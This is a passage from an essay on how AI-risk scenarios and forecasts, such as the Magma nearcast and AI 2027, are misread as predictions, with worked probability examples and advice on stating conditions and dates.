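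He gave two main reasons for the mistake. His estimate of the danger had once been far higher, and he spent much of his time arguing with people who still thought takeover very likely, so 10–20% had come to feel low. He also saw his job as helping developers make the best of whatever situation they were in, and left it to others to keep them out of bad ones. Conversations with Greenblatt and with Beth Barnes, who was working on safety standards for AI companies, changed his mind about how the plan should sound.

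The nearcast itself made the mistake easier because its plan depended on an assumption that readers could forget. Shlegeris had assumed that if Magma didn't use its AI, somebody else's would probably cause a catastrophe. A plan with a 15% risk of takeover may well be the best one available in that case, but otherwise the company could choose not to deploy. A reader who forgets the assumption could take the talk as permission to build the system, but Shlegeris thought the plan made sense only for developers already in exceptionally bad circumstances, after the world had failed to coordinate.

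He suggested in the preface that people worried about takeover should perhaps aim for a risk of about 1%, a tenth or less of the risk under his plan. Companies might achieve this by automating research over a decade instead of a year, and by finding better arguments for their systems' safety than the rough tests in his plan. He still thought companies would probably do something even riskier than his plan, so he considered it worth improving.

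Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected instead to the talk's title, which referred to "the current alignment plan". He thought this made it sound as though the field had agreed on one. Shlegeris accepted the criticism and told his audience that his claims were fairly uncontroversial among researchers doing experiments at large AI companies, but much more controversial on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion. He also admitted that he would mix what companies would do with what they should do, and hoped this wouldn't confuse people. It easily could, because a sentence like "Magma trains its model on human ratings" might be a prediction about companies, advice to them or just part of the story.

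Habryka's complaint is the only reaction from a reader cited here. The preface shows that Shlegeris thought his talk was misleading, but it isn't evidence that anyone in the audience came to believe a 15% risk of takeover was fine.

### A forecast that some readers took for a device

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it automates AI research and builds systems far more capable than people. The scenario has two endings, one in which everyone dies and one in which people slow down in time. Kokotajlo led the project, and his co-authors included Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. Lifland had warned in 2022 that people would take such stories too seriously. Explaining the group's motives in an interview for the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said they thought there were no good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through.

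*AI 2027* opens with the words "We predict", but the prediction is that superhuman AI will have an enormous effect over the next decade, with no mention of 2027. Manuel recommended the scenario to the Effective Altruism Forum in a post also titled *AI 2027*, calling it the best-researched account he knew of a "plausible" risk. Readers therefore encountered it as a prediction and as a plausible story at about the same time.

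The AI 2027 team did believe in the date, with qualifications. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the group began writing and had moved to 2028 by publication. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year. Alexander's answer to whether they really expected things to move so fast was "Sort of no".

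The most likely year (the mode) can come before the median because some of the probability falls on much later years. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2025, 13% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 15% in 2028, and spreads the other 47% thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2028, because the total reaches only 38% by the end of 2027 and passes 50% during 2028. If she sets a scenario in 2027, she still thinks there is a 62% chance that AGI will come later. One of Kokotajlo's co-authors has defended setting a scenario in the most likely year, provided it falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles of the author's distribution and the author is open about this.

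Some readers treated *AI 2027* as something close to a nearcast, supposing that its date was only a device. In a mid-2025 LessWrong discussion under *Consider chilling out in 2028*, one person asked whether the date was an honest estimate or had been chosen because it was close enough to frighten people. Another guessed that its authors gave perhaps a 10% chance to transformative AI by 2027 and wanted others to take that seriously. A third wrote that the scenario "simply takes the premise" that two uncertain technical developments both happen in 2027.

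Kokotajlo replied that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short, and that he now gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028. He said he and his co-authors had finished a draft the previous December and then spent months revising it. A footnote on the front page already gave their medians as somewhat later than 2027.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in which Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with what had happened. Readers who mistake a forecast like AI 2027 for a conditional analysis exempt it from a test that Lifland and Kokotajlo had accepted. Grading Karnofsky's nearcast in this way would make little sense, because the date in its Magma scenario was an assumption.

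Saffron Huang, who works on the societal effects of AI, found it hard to tell what kind of document she was reading. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she said the narrative was so smooth that she couldn't see which claims rested on which research, or what the authors "throw their weight behind". She also complained of "mixed signals", because the authors presented themselves as skilled forecasters who had done extensive research but said they weren't committed to this particular scenario. She made the same objection to one of their graphs, which showed a definite line although the authors said their uncertainty was very large. She thought people fixate on the line even if a later remark tells them it is uncertain.

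The two signals are compatible, since a forecaster can think one course of events more likely than any other and still expect it not to happen. But readers had to work this out themselves. Huang also thought the story made the future look inevitable, although it includes a reminder near the end that it is a forecast and not a recommendation. She said a friend who worked in AI safety had found it discouraging. Her interviewer suspected that if an event predicted for November 2025 failed to happen, the authors would say the general trend still held. They did publish grades, which partly answers that suspicion, though they assigned the grades themselves.

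### Press reports of a later date

Over the following months, Kokotajlo moved his median later.

| When he stated it | Kokotajlo's median for AGI |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 |
| Mid-2025, in the reply on LessWrong | end of 2028 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 |
| November 2025 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |

Several newspapers reported the change around the start of 2026. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project thought the reports contained substantial errors and responded in January with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

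According to that post, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the group's old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. Kokotajlo's old median was 2028, so the comparison made his change of mind look about a year bigger than it was. They also attributed to him a prediction that the group's website had calculated from Lifland's estimates.

The group took some of the blame, conceding that it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. A note in the corner of the website said whose estimates the default display used, but the group changed the default to Kokotajlo's. A correct explanation elsewhere on the page doesn't help much when a reporter in a hurry copies the number in the middle of the screen.

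eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) treated the scenario as fiction, referring to "2027 science-fiction predictions", but also said that Kokotajlo's influence came partly from his record of good predictions. BTW Media's *Former OpenAI researcher revises AGI timeline* discussed policy, suggesting that a slower forecast might shift attention from apocalyptic scenarios to gradual safety work, though it added that the risks had not disappeared.

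That suggestion relies heavily on one man's median forecast, and by April 2026 he had moved his forecasts earlier again. Even if he hadn't, many decisions would have stayed the same. If a planner copied his revision and lowered her credence in arrival by 2030 from 65% to 50%, it would still be far above a planning threshold of 17%. The revision would change her decision only if her threshold were between 50% and 65%.

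The year in a title can mislead in the same way. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter, in an update delayed by work on a new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. A reader who took the years in that title and in *AI 2027* as predictions would wrongly conclude that the group's timelines had lengthened by thirteen years.

### When one date stands for the whole argument

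*Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed that if the world still felt much the same in January 2028, people worried about AI should stop and reconsider their focus on doom. This made the date in *AI 2027* a test of a much wider concern that doesn't depend on that date, though the proposal didn't reject the scenario or claim that AI was harmless.

The first commenter objected that most people he knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032–2037 the most likely period. He estimated that about 80% of the predictions on record gave no reason to expect anything dramatic by 2028. The person who replied wrote, "I honestly didn't know that," and said almost everything they had heard was about AGI in the next few years. This exchange is the clearest documented case here of a reader misunderstanding what others believe, and it happened on a forum where people constantly discuss timelines.

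How much a quiet 2028 should change someone's mind depends on what she expected beforehand. Suppose one person gives transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving before 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2034. If 2028 begins without it, and she learns nothing else, her chance of arrival by the end of 2034 becomes

(0.50 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) ≈ 0.41.

Another person starts at 70% before 2028 and 90% by the end of 2034. The same calculation gives

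(0.90 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.67.

The second person has lost 23 percentage points and has good reason to doubt the method that produced her 70%, while the first has lost 9 and has little to reconsider. Someone who wrote a nearcast set in 2027 would change only her timeline if 2028 were uneventful.

The first commenter also agreed that public discussion was biased towards very early dates. He thought the bias had a reasonable cause, since early arrival is the case that would require action now. But he expected many people to believe that the field had confidently predicted early arrival, and to hold this against it if the AI came later. They too would be mistaking an assumption for a prediction, but this can happen without any single author misleading them. If fifty researchers each write about early arrival because they think preparing for it is valuable, their readers see fifty documents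 about early arrival and may never see when any of the researchers expects the AI to arrive.

Another commenter doubted that strategy explained the imbalance. He argued that alarming dates spread more easily than distant ones, so people should correct for that before deciding how much extra attention early arrival deserves. The first commenter said he would be glad to help with a scenario like *AI 2027* but set later.

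### Documents written for planners

Officials and funders need to know whether a document predicts something or assumes it, and some documents make this fairly clear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which the policy research organisation RAND published in April 2026, says at the outset that it endorses no particular forecast or scenario. It advises planners to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools", and compares AGI with a crisis over Taiwan, which governments prepare for without first agreeing how likely it is.

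RAND's researchers also state the main assumption behind their analysis, that investment and technical progress will continue roughly as they have been. They say that this could fail, that a long stagnation would raise quite different questions, and that they don't analyze that case. A planner who expects stagnation can therefore see that much of the advice isn't meant for her.

They also want forecasters to ask more conditional questions. An official who is told that some event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether anything she does would change it. She would learn more from separate estimates of how quickly AI will advance with and without a new investment programme.

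The separation isn't perfect. At one point the report says its "central finding" is that the window for building institutions able to respond is narrowing, which depends on some view of how soon AGI might arrive. The claim may well be right, and the evidence that forecasts have moved earlier supports it, but it is a claim about timelines in a document that endorses none, and an official who quotes it alone will be quoting a prediction.

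RAND's report calls *AI 2027* a "scenario exercise", which suggests an analytical device, but also treats it as the most detailed public statement of the view that AGI will come soon from more computing power. The second description fits what Kokotajlo said about his own beliefs. RAND's wording may not mean much, since language models did the primary drafting of its report and people then checked and revised it.

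Writers can also avoid the problem by recommending measures that don't depend on a date, as Google DeepMind's researchers did with their "anytime" approach, but such recommendations don't help someone decide whether to drop a five-year project.

### Keeping the condition in view

An author can start by saying how likely she thinks her scenario is. Cotra did this in the scenario itself, where readers would easily see it. Karnofsky gave his timeline in a separate series of posts, so readers had to know it existed. The estimate should also cover all the scenario's conditions, not just its date.

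If she publishes her overall estimate of the risk beside the conditional one, readers can do more than correct a false impression. Take the invented numbers used earlier, and suppose she writes: "I think there is a 10% chance that these conditions hold. If they do, I put the risk of catastrophe at 50%. My overall estimate is 23%." A reader can then work out what she must believe about every other future:

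(0.23 − 0.10 × 0.50) / 0.90 = 0.20.

A reader who thinks the conditions have a 60% chance of being met can substitute that figure and get 38%, using the whole analysis without accepting the author's timeline.

The "if" also needs to be in the sentences people are likely to quote, because the cases here suggest that footnotes, information boxes and notes in the corner of a page get left out when the number is repeated. "There is a 50% chance of catastrophe if a company like Magma is a year from transformative AI" is clumsier than "there is a 50% chance of catastrophe", but a journalist would have to edit it to misreport it. Titles and graphs need the same care. Kokotajlo has said that, with hindsight, *What Superintelligence Looks Like* would have been a better title than *AI 2027*.

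The qualifier "in this scenario" would be useless in advice, but the author can give the planning threshold instead, as in "Companies should write a shutdown procedure now if they see at least a one-in-six chance of transformative AI within two years." A sceptic who thinks the chance is lower then knows she can ignore the advice. For a plan like Shlegeris's, the author should also say whether she expects companies to follow it, wants them to, or merely prefers it to something worse.

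None of this guarantees a careful reading. Someone in the LessWrong discussion argued that most people can't hold a 10% chance of disaster in mind, and assume that it either will or won't happen. Readers may also argue about a stated credence and skip the analysis. An author who has no number she trusts can give a range, or write that she has no estimate and that nobody should infer one from the length of the scenario.

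She should date any estimate she gives. Kokotajlo's median moved by more than two years in the nine months after *AI 2027* appeared, and some people reading the scenario today will mistake its footnote for his current view.
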